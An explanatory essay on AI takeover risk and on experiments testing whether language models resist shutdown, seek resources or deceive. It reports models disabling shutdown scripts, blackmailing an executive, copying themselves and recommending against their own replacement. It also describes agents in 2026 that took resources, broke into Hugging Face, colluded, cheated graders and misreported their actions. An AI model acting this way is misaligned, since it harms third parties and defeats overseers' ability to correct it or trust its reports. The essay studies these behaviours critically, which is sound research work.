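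On 9 November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (transcript in Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. His comparison of the odds to a coin flip applied only if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hoped the real risk was much lower. He considered deaths a separate question, and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards.

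Multiplying Christiano's 15% from September by his 50% from 2023 gives a 7.5% chance that a takeover kills billions of people within three years. This is a rough illustration, because he made the estimates three years apart, sounded more alarmed by November and regards any such number as a subjective opinion.

Shulman argued in 2023 that the difference between a 50% chance of death and near-certain death matters because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He said that telling them death was almost certain would mislead them if it wasn't. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, and said he had thought less about the exact odds of survival because he mainly cared about making the whole future of the universe go well. Christiano thinks risks of 10%, 50% and 90% are all unacceptable. He said in Toronto that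 even if nobody died, a takeover would end human self-determination and leave people in much the same position as gorillas are now.

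## Do current AI systems resist shutdown or take resources?

Those estimates all concern machines that nobody has built, but companies already sell language models as agents that can run programs, send emails and use websites. Researchers can give one of these agents a job, let it discover that someone is about to switch it off or that it could use resources it has no right to, and record what it does. They are trying to measure its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do.

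### What an experiment has to rule out

If a model disables its off switch during such a test, it may have inferred that being switched off would prevent it from finishing the task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But it could also have disabled the switch for more mundane reasons.

A model that resists shutdown may have misunderstood its instructions. If a user asks for ten answers and mentions that the computer will switch off after the third, a model could reasonably conclude that the user cares more about the answers than about the shutdown. Researchers can check this by telling the model plainly which instruction takes priority.

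The model may have been playing a role. If a company plans to replace its AI in a test scenario and the AI comes across a manager's secrets, the scenario reads like the opening of a thriller, and a model might supply the expected ending. Dull, realistic settings make this less likely, as does giving the model no character to play.

The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual because researchers are watching, or worse because nothing it does in a simulation hurts anybody. Researchers search models' written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

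Even a model that passes all these checks might only be repeating a habit from training, such as keeping programs running. The best test is to make the action useless for the task and see whether the model still does it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes this test in an experiment meant to avoid the problems that made the most famous results of 2025 hard to interpret.

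### Off switches and blackmail

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. In the results reviewed in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the script run.

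The fall from 79 to 7 suggests that o3 mostly interfered because nobody had told it not to. Even the stricter instructions conflicted with the model's task of finishing the maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the models seemed to be trying to complete this task, and that they stopped resisting in their runs once the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of Palisade's original result.

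In October 2025 Palisade repeated the test with instructions that put shutdown above everything else. Resistance fell, but most of the models still resisted sometimes, and xAI's Grok 4 interfered in about 90% of runs. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. This result fits a drive to survive and a drive to finish the task equally well, because a model that never runs again can't finish its problems. Palisade suggested that training might be partly responsible, because developers reward models for correct answers in maths and coding, and models can learn from this to work around obstacles.

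Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) caused more alarm. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of one scenario, which The Jerusalem Post misreported as misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The researchers had removed milder ways for the model to achieve its goals, and they had not seen similar behaviour in ordinary use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

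Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This difference counts against the simplest version of the view that the contrived scenario led the model to role-play. A model that was just playing along should have blackmailed the executive at least as often when it recognised the story. However, what a model writes about its beliefs is imperfect evidence of them.

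Later training reduced the blackmail. Chin reports that Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described agents in other tests that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human to act for them. Chin takes this as a sign that when developers suppress one bad behaviour, the same motive reappears in another form. The follow-up can't establish that, because it used new scenarios and nobody has shown that the old and new failures shared a motive.

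### Did the researchers supply the motive?

An April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine argued that the scariest stories about AI leave out what the researchers told it to do. In one story, which Harari has repeated on television, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied that it had poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the job, though GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight.

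The essay also criticizes a test by Apollo Research, in which a model learned that its company planned to replace it and copied itself to another server. Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. The model then read in the company's emails that the replacement would end work on that goal, and how it might copy itself. Quanta Magazine is right that the test can't show that a chatbot wants to survive as humans do. Apollo itself described the work as a test of capability. Even with a strongly worded goal, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in only about 2% of Apollo's tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring less than 1% of the time.

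An experiment can give a model a goal and still be a fair test of the theory. According to the theory, reasons to resist shutdown follow from the goal, and Russell's coffee robot also gets its goal from a person. But telling the model that nothing else matters spoils the test, because it removes any other values that might have kept the model from resisting. Critics such as Thorstad expect those values to determine whether a system resists.

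The criticism also applies to the main version of Anthropic's blackmail test, where the researchers assigned a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. It applies less to the versions without that conflict, in which some models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. It doesn't apply to Palisade's test, which asked only for maths and whose weakness was unclear instructions, or to *Instrumental Choices*, which gave the models ordinary office work.

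### Seven office jobs

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven jobs that a company might hand to a remote assistant. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. The instructions never suggested the shortcut, so the model had to find it among the files and tools. In three jobs, the shortcut meant taking resources: credits from another team's budget, time on a computer cluster through someone else's account, or tokens from a restricted reserve. In three others, it meant tampering with a control, such as a maintenance stop, a program that shut down expensive computing, or the scheduled removal of the virtual computer the model was working on. In the last job, the model could leave hidden notes for its own future sessions.

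The researchers prepared eight versions of every job and ran each version three times with each model, which makes 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 runs. A program then checked what the model had changed on the computer, so the result didn't depend on what the model wrote about itself. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The differences that the researchers report between versions correspond to these counts:

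| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Rule worded vaguely | 14 | 6.7% |
| Forbidden, success critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, success critical, existential wording | 3 | 1.4% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |

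When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, the models took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. The overall rate of 5.1% slightly overstates disobedience, because 18 of the 86 cases come from versions that permitted the shortcut.

In the versions of the experiment that permitted the shortcut, models took it 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. A model with a drive to acquire money or computing power should have taken it in both cases. These models rarely took resources or tampered with controls unless doing so served the job. This is consistent with Pinker and LeCun's view that machines lack an evolved drive to acquire things, and with Omohundro and Bostrom's view that a machine doesn't need one to take resources.

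In the coffee robot calculation, a more valuable task gives the robot more reason to disable its switch. But when the researchers told the models that success was critical, the number of shortcuts stayed at 4. This is probably because the models usually succeeded by the official procedure anyway, so the shortcut could add little to their chances, however important the task was. A fairer test would tell the models that success was critical and also block the official procedure, but none of the eight versions did both.

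Some companies' models took the shortcut far more often than others'. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took it in 29 of its 168 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28, together two-thirds of all cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their combined runs, and two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never did. If competence alone made models take shortcuts, the strongest models would not have differed this much.

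Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of the cases. The researchers had other AI models review the records of all 86, and these reviewers found a genuine shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules before it broke them or used the shortcut. In one budget job, for example, two models had done everything allowed and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

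Some models also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. The researchers don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, and they saw no sign of coherent planning against the users. Models clearly remarked on being in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and they took the shortcut in one of those 11.

Simple measures made shortcuts less common in a follow-up test of the two Gemini models. The test used the three jobs that had produced most of the cases and again blocked the official procedure. Without these measures, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder to report problems rather than break rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving the models an official way to record that a job was stuck. The samples are small, but the results suggest that some shortcuts happen because an agent has no acceptable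 way to leave a job unfinished.

### Would a model recommend its own replacement?

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give inconsistent advice about their own replacement. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company compares the AI system it uses with a possible replacement that scores up to five points higher on average. Each model advised the company twice, first in the role of the current system and then in the role of the replacement. The scores stayed the same, so a model that based its advice on them would give the same advice both times.

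The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system and switching when it is the new one. Among 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 models exceeded 40%. A model that chose at random would score 25%, but it would recommend the other system in both roles equally often. Most of the models with a published breakdown almost never did that.

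The reversals were most common when the two systems' scores were less than two points apart. One model wrote in its reasoning that the new system looked better on every measure, then planned to "mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs", none of which appeared in the prompt. It advised the company to keep the old system.

The researchers also asked models to judge the same scores as an outsider, to find out which role distorted their advice. Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its outsider judgment in about 86% of scenarios when it was the replacement, but in only 32% when it was the system in use. So most of the bias came from the role that faced removal.

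This is good evidence of biased advice but weak evidence of a wish to survive, because the design doesn't rule out role-play. The prompts cast the model as the company's payroll chatbot or coding assistant, sometimes ordered it to speak in the first person, and in some cases asked whether the company should "fight to retain it". A salesperson who represented first the old system and then the new one would reverse their advice in the same way. The neutral version can't separate the two explanations because it removes both the role and the self-interest. A better control would ask the model to speak for something else the company might replace, such as its accounting software. If the reversals were just as common, advocacy would explain the bias.

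The models' behaviour under their real names also fits poorly with a survival motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Either replacement would have put it out of use, so this looks more like a preference for its own brand, unless the model in some sense treated the successor as itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred in the opposite direction, arguing against its own side in about 24% of the invented scenarios and, under its real name, often accepting rivals with worse scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect deference as much as good judgement.

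More reasoning usually reduced the bias. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b had a rate of 69.8% when it reasoned briefly and 37.9% when it reasoned at length. If the bias came from models working out that they needed to survive, longer reasoning should have increased it. Longer reasoning may also have given the models more time to recognise that they were being tested. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%.

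### The incidents of 2026

All of these experiments took place in settings that researchers had prepared. An unplanned case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR tests AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

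The trouble usually began when OpenAI unintentionally gave agents impossible exercises. The agents looked for ways to cheat and worked together to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In *Instrumental Choices*, too, agents took the most shortcuts when they couldn't complete a job by the permitted route.

The agents also took resources, including computing capacity that someone else had rented and, later, administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems. This is power-seeking in the sense of acquiring resources or influence beyond what the task permits, and the agents did it for the sake of a score. But their conduct is hard to reconcile with an overriding drive to survive, because some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercises, and others ended their own runs to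 gather information for the group.

METR's account also doesn't describe hostility towards Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They tried to falsify records of their own actions, but the reasoning that METR saw was about deceiving the scoring program. One of the investigators adds in a shorter summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026). They are best described as knowing about a rule and giving it too little weight. We don't know whether they would have stopped short of something worse, because METR didn't investigate this.

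METR's evidence has gaps. The investigators had to rely on AI systems, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long records. They couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". An agent's written reasons also may not be the real causes of what it did.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company describes most of this as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as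 given. That resembles the Hugging Face case on a much smaller scale.

Other cases look like mistakes. While carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content without meaning to deceive anyone. The tip gained Claude nothing, so it doesn't show aggression or the pursuit of an instrumental goal.

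Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases in July, when *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and explained that Claude had been told each time that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. An agent that believes it is attacking a practice target isn't knowingly breaking a rule, but these cases show that a model's false belief that it is in a test can make it more dangerous.

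### From today's models to a superintelligence

A good score in an experiment is weak evidence of how a model will behave, even over the next few months. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in its 168 office runs, but an early version of it was responsible for one of the four break-ins, in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had a perfect record, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. The small number of runs is part of the explanation. A model that takes a shortcut in 1.8% of runs still has about a 5% chance of taking none in 168, if the runs are independent. A company that runs that model 50,000 times should expect shortcuts in about 900 runs.

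Tests of single agents can also miss what agents do in groups. Of 533 agents that were exchanging messages some hours before the Hugging Face attack began, more than 90% joined it. Nobody could have predicted this from the rate of a few per cent among agents working alone.

The results also don't form a trend that anyone could extend to a superintelligence. In the replacement test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a self-preservation rate of 20.3% and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the more capable models, had the lowest rate of all. Anthropic largely eliminated blackmail in its own test through training, which is encouraging because it means developers can change these tendencies. It also means that a superintelligence's conduct would depend on how people had trained it, which we can't learn from current models.

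A superintelligence would also have options that today's models lack. GPT-5.5 might have reported its missing 500 credits because it was trained to respect such rules, and a more capable system with the same training might do the same. But Bostrom's pi machine, which cooperates only while that serves its goal, would also report the shortfall. The better a system is at recognising tests, the less its good behaviour in them shows whether it respects the rules or is cooperating strategically.

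The experiments provide the least evidence about open-ended goals, which matter most to the argument for convergence. Every task in *Instrumental Choices* had an end, and most agents did the work and stopped, as Mitchell would expect of someone sent for coffee. That is weak evidence about a machine whose goal is to get as much of something as possible. In 2025, Palisade's researchers said that models could not yet plan and carry out a strategy for their own survival. That reassurance has been much weaker since July 2026, when hundreds of agents kept up a coordinated effort for several days, even though they were only trying to pass a test.

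## Do systems trained on human writing acquire human motives?

The projection argument assumes that machines share none of the history that made primates aggressive. This assumption fits language models poorly because, although they did not evolve, they are first trained to predict text written by people who did. That text is full of jealousy, revenge and conquest, but also of kept promises and parents who worry about their children. A model might pick up rivalry and fear from it, or kindness and restraint, without any developer intending this. Describing the model in human terms could then be a fair prediction rather than a projection.

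### From predicting text to playing a character

In the first stage of training, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next part of a document. To do this well, it needs some grasp of what the people in the document want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the raw version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was given the opening of a story about Linda, who hopes a former colleague, David, will recommend her for a job. In the continuation it wrote, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. A program can hardly write that without some working model of ambition and of how people hide it.

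Developers then turn the predictor into a product through post-training. They format its input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", reinforce the replies they like and discourage the rest. According to Marks and colleagues, this selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already portray. People who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with that character rather than with the underlying predictor.

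The account explains some puzzling results. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and the models began to express wishes to harm humans or take over the world, though neither appeared in the code. A person who secretly plants flaws in someone else's program is more likely than average to be malicious, and training seems to have shifted the Assistant toward that sort of person.

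A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1% of the characters that might be answering are malicious and the rest are conscientious. Malicious ones write insecure code half the time, and conscientious ones do so by accident 1% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability that the character is malicious from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. But suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and both kinds of character would usually oblige. The answer would then be almost no evidence of which kind wrote it. Real training doesn't literally do this calculation, but researchers found the same pattern. When they changed the prompts to request insecure code openly, training on insecure code no longer made the models broadly hostile.

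Models also draw on fiction about machines. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this. Bostrom used a paperclip-making machine to illustrate a mind with no human motives, and his example had become part of the human writing from which models learn how an AI behaves. Because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the answer shows that Claude drew on this writing, but not that it was hiding anything.

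### How firmly does the character hold?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, including editor, gamer, ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers. They then averaged the activity inside the network for each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed.

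In all three models, the characters differed most along a line from consultants and reviewers to bards and ghosts. The models' ordinary Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. For one model, Gemma 2 27B, the researchers could also examine a version without post-training, and they found nearly the same line. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant by drawing on helpful human professionals the model can already imitate.

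When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant's end, it became more willing to claim to be someone else, and a harder push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Ordinary conversations could also draw models out of character, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or demanded that a model reflect on its own nature, while programming questions kept them in it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide. The researchers could reduce such behaviour by keeping the activity within its normal range, but they concluded that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. Anthropic recalls a bigger, public slip in *Persona vectors*, when xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a short time.

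If Marks and colleagues are right, a model that talks to users is always playing a role, so the objection that it was only playing one in a shutdown test does not set the test apart from ordinary use. Mitchell also acknowledges that role-play can do real harm. The objection is still useful for prediction, because a model that acts like a villain only in scenes resembling a thriller is less dangerous in an ordinary office.

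### Desperation, anger and blackmail

A character needs something like emotions to be convincing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for them inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the network's activity on each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector, which they could measure in other situations or strengthen artificially.

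The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says that a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the user still sounded cheerful.

Strengthening a vector also changed what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities, 64 activities in all, and used its choices to rate each activity the way chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would then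 choose the altered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

The team then returned to Anthropic's blackmail test. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised this to 72%, while the reverse lowered it to zero. According to Anthropic's summary (2026), which has the same title as the paper, the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

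Blackmail out of desperation is hard to tell apart from blackmail out of calculation, because both would protect the model from replacement. The difference is clearer with anger. A moderate increase in the "angry" vector led to more blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage. A machine that cared only about avoiding replacement would have kept the secret to bargain with, while an angry person might well have revealed it.

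The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross deny that any of this amounts to emotion, even in a functional sense. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last. In Claude, they argue, the vectors merely influence the next words, as any other part of the context does. They also point out that the same emotion produces varying patterns in human brains, so a single consistent "fear" pattern looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear. Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They found no lasting mood in the network's activity, and when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the emotions of whichever character it is writing about.

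Goldenberg and Gross may be right about the word, but a concept of desperation that more than triples the rate of blackmail is dangerous whatever psychologists call it. Their point about duration matters more for predicting harm. A person can hold a grudge for years, while a pattern that changes with each passage might disappear when the subject changes. But an agent can look back over everything in its current record, so something that works like a grudge could last as long as the record. The experiments also rely on artificial pushes, so they show what the vectors can do but not how often they cause trouble in normal use.

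In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, strengthening the model's internal representation of "desperate" made it cheat more often. Its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical as it did so. This should worry people who monitor AI systems, because anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cause.

### Do stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

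If models learn how an AI should act from what people write about AI, they might have learned to behave badly from decades of stories about machines like HAL and Skynet. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training small models that differed only in their text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile non-human minds from fiction. Two more got the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

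The researchers then described situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. They had written matching documents for the questions inspired by articles, but not for those inspired by textbooks. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
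|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model that picked between two answers at random would choose the bad one 50% of the time, so 51% could mean that the extra documents left the model with no preference rather than a preference for power. The extra documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

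All four models then went through the same post-training on more than two million practice conversations. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, while the one trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, though in other versions of the experiment the harm persisted.

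People who write about dangerous AI are probably not making it much more dangerous, and deleting their work would help less than adding examples of well-behaved AI. The models tested were far smaller than commercial ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out tasks. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's experience that stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail in Claude.

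### Strange minds or familiar ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce good scores in training. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can mean several things by calling AI alien. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because the process that creates it is so unlike biology. His description of the process is plainly true of language models, but an unfamiliar process could still produce familiar behaviour.

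Marks and colleagues expect that, if the persona account is right, dangerous behaviour should come from traits that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They describe one way that the story Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, in which overworked AIs turn vengeful, could happen. A model that portrays a human-like Assistant might also portray it as resenting forced labour, and the character could then sabotage its developer. The model would only need to be good at predicting what a vengeful character would do next, even if it lacked the brain circuits that make people vengeful.

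There is good evidence that models' likeness to people is shallow in places. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 well-known scenarios but diverged when the researchers changed a few words. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally. Models also make mistakes that hardly any adult would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of gibberish can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse.

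Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to limited ability, just as an author who knows no chemistry would write a chemist badly. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any odd behaviour, which makes the theory hard to refute. They are also unsure whether the character accounts for all of the model's behaviour. On one view, the underlying model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the opposite view, it works like a computer running a simulation and has no aims apart from those of the characters in it. The emotion vectors and the map of 275 roles cannot rule out the first view, because both describe the characters and not any aims the underlying model might have.

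Carlsmith addressed the dispute in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. Carlsmith argues that natural selection couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes as such because they had no concept of a gene. A language model, by contrast, acquires human concepts of honesty and harm before post-training begins, so post-training can build on them. Carlsmith accepts that a machine can understand honesty without being honest, but thinks the early understanding makes an honest motive more likely.

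Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat every bizarre episode with a chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such episodes as evidence that it is easier than they thought. When models have resisted shutdown or deceived people, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, after Carlsmith wrote, did so to get a better score, which is also a fairly familiar motive.

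Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong answer to this, which is that good behaviour from a system too weak to seize control is poor evidence of what it would do with more power. Bostrom's pi machine illustrates the same point. Nobody can safely observe in advance what a system would do with that power.

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current models have alien motives underneath, but denies that catastrophe follows. Image-recognition programs classify pictures differently from people and make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many jobs. Likewise, an AI needn't share human values exactly if it follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Carlsmith compares this refusal to a person's rule against lying. Someone who keeps the rule won't lie now even to prevent five lies later, because the rule forbids the act of lying whatever its effect on the total number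 of lies.

In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on how its ambition compares with its fear of failing and its reluctance to attempt one at all. Suppose it values control of the world at 10, a failed attempt at −20, the act itself at −3 and leaving things alone at 0. With a 30% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 − 3 = −14, so the AI holds back. With a 99% chance, it is worth 9.9 − 0.2 − 3 = 6.7, so the AI goes ahead. Fear of failure protects people only while failure is likely. Once success is nearly certain, their safety depends on the AI's reluctance, which would have to exceed 9.7 in this example to prevent an attempt.

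Carlsmith concedes that a machine pursuing an ambitious goal might find a way around its reluctance to take certain actions, as the coffee robot did by locking the kitchen door. An alien sense of what counts as lying would make this worse, because people couldn't predict which deceptions the machine wouldn't count as lies. The comparison with image recognition is weakest here, since a program that mistakes a cat for a dog can be corrected. Carlsmith is more hopeful about machines of intermediate ability, which could help with alignment research, but calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on alien drives in machines cleverer than people.

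The economist Robin Hanson argued in September 2026 that people are making the same mistake about AIs that they have long made about outsiders, regarding both as clever but ruthless barbarians who understand only force. In his view, culture makes people civilised, and AIs inherit that culture from their makers as children do. American slaveholders said that freed slaves would kill them all, and they were wrong. Hanson also warns that those treated as barbarians may behave like barbarians for a time.

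That warning has some support from Marks and colleagues' worry about resentment. The comparison with slavery is weaker. Enslaved people had the same capacity for sympathy as other humans, whereas a model inherits a written record of sympathy, and nobody knows how much of the capacity comes with it. Culture also passes on both conquest and manners. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had absorbed enough of both to know the attack was wrong, but they still joined in. Children also grow up among adults about as capable as themselves, who can stop them if they turn out badly. Hanson gives a good reason to distrust fear of the unfamiliar, but a fear can be correct even if it comes from prejudice.

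### What do models learn about animals?

If AIs inherit human culture, they presumably inherit its view of animals too. Rise for Animals quotes Sam Tucker of Open Paws, who says that people excuse their use of animals by pointing to their own greater intelligence. An AI that learned this reasoning could one day apply it to people. It would have to learn that animals count for less and that intelligence is the reason, and then extend that reasoning to humans.

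Models have largely learned that animals count for less than humans. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average the models recognised 86% as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur (49%) more often than meat (28%), much as Western public opinion does. AnimalHarmBench, an earlier benchmark by Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), used artificial questions and questions from Reddit to test for answers that risk harm to animals.

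*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested models' actions instead of their opinions. Ten recent models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 about 19%. These scores overstate the models' indifference, because the researchers deliberately wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request most closely. For example, when a customer asked for an authentic spectacle in Seville, the closest match was a bullfight.

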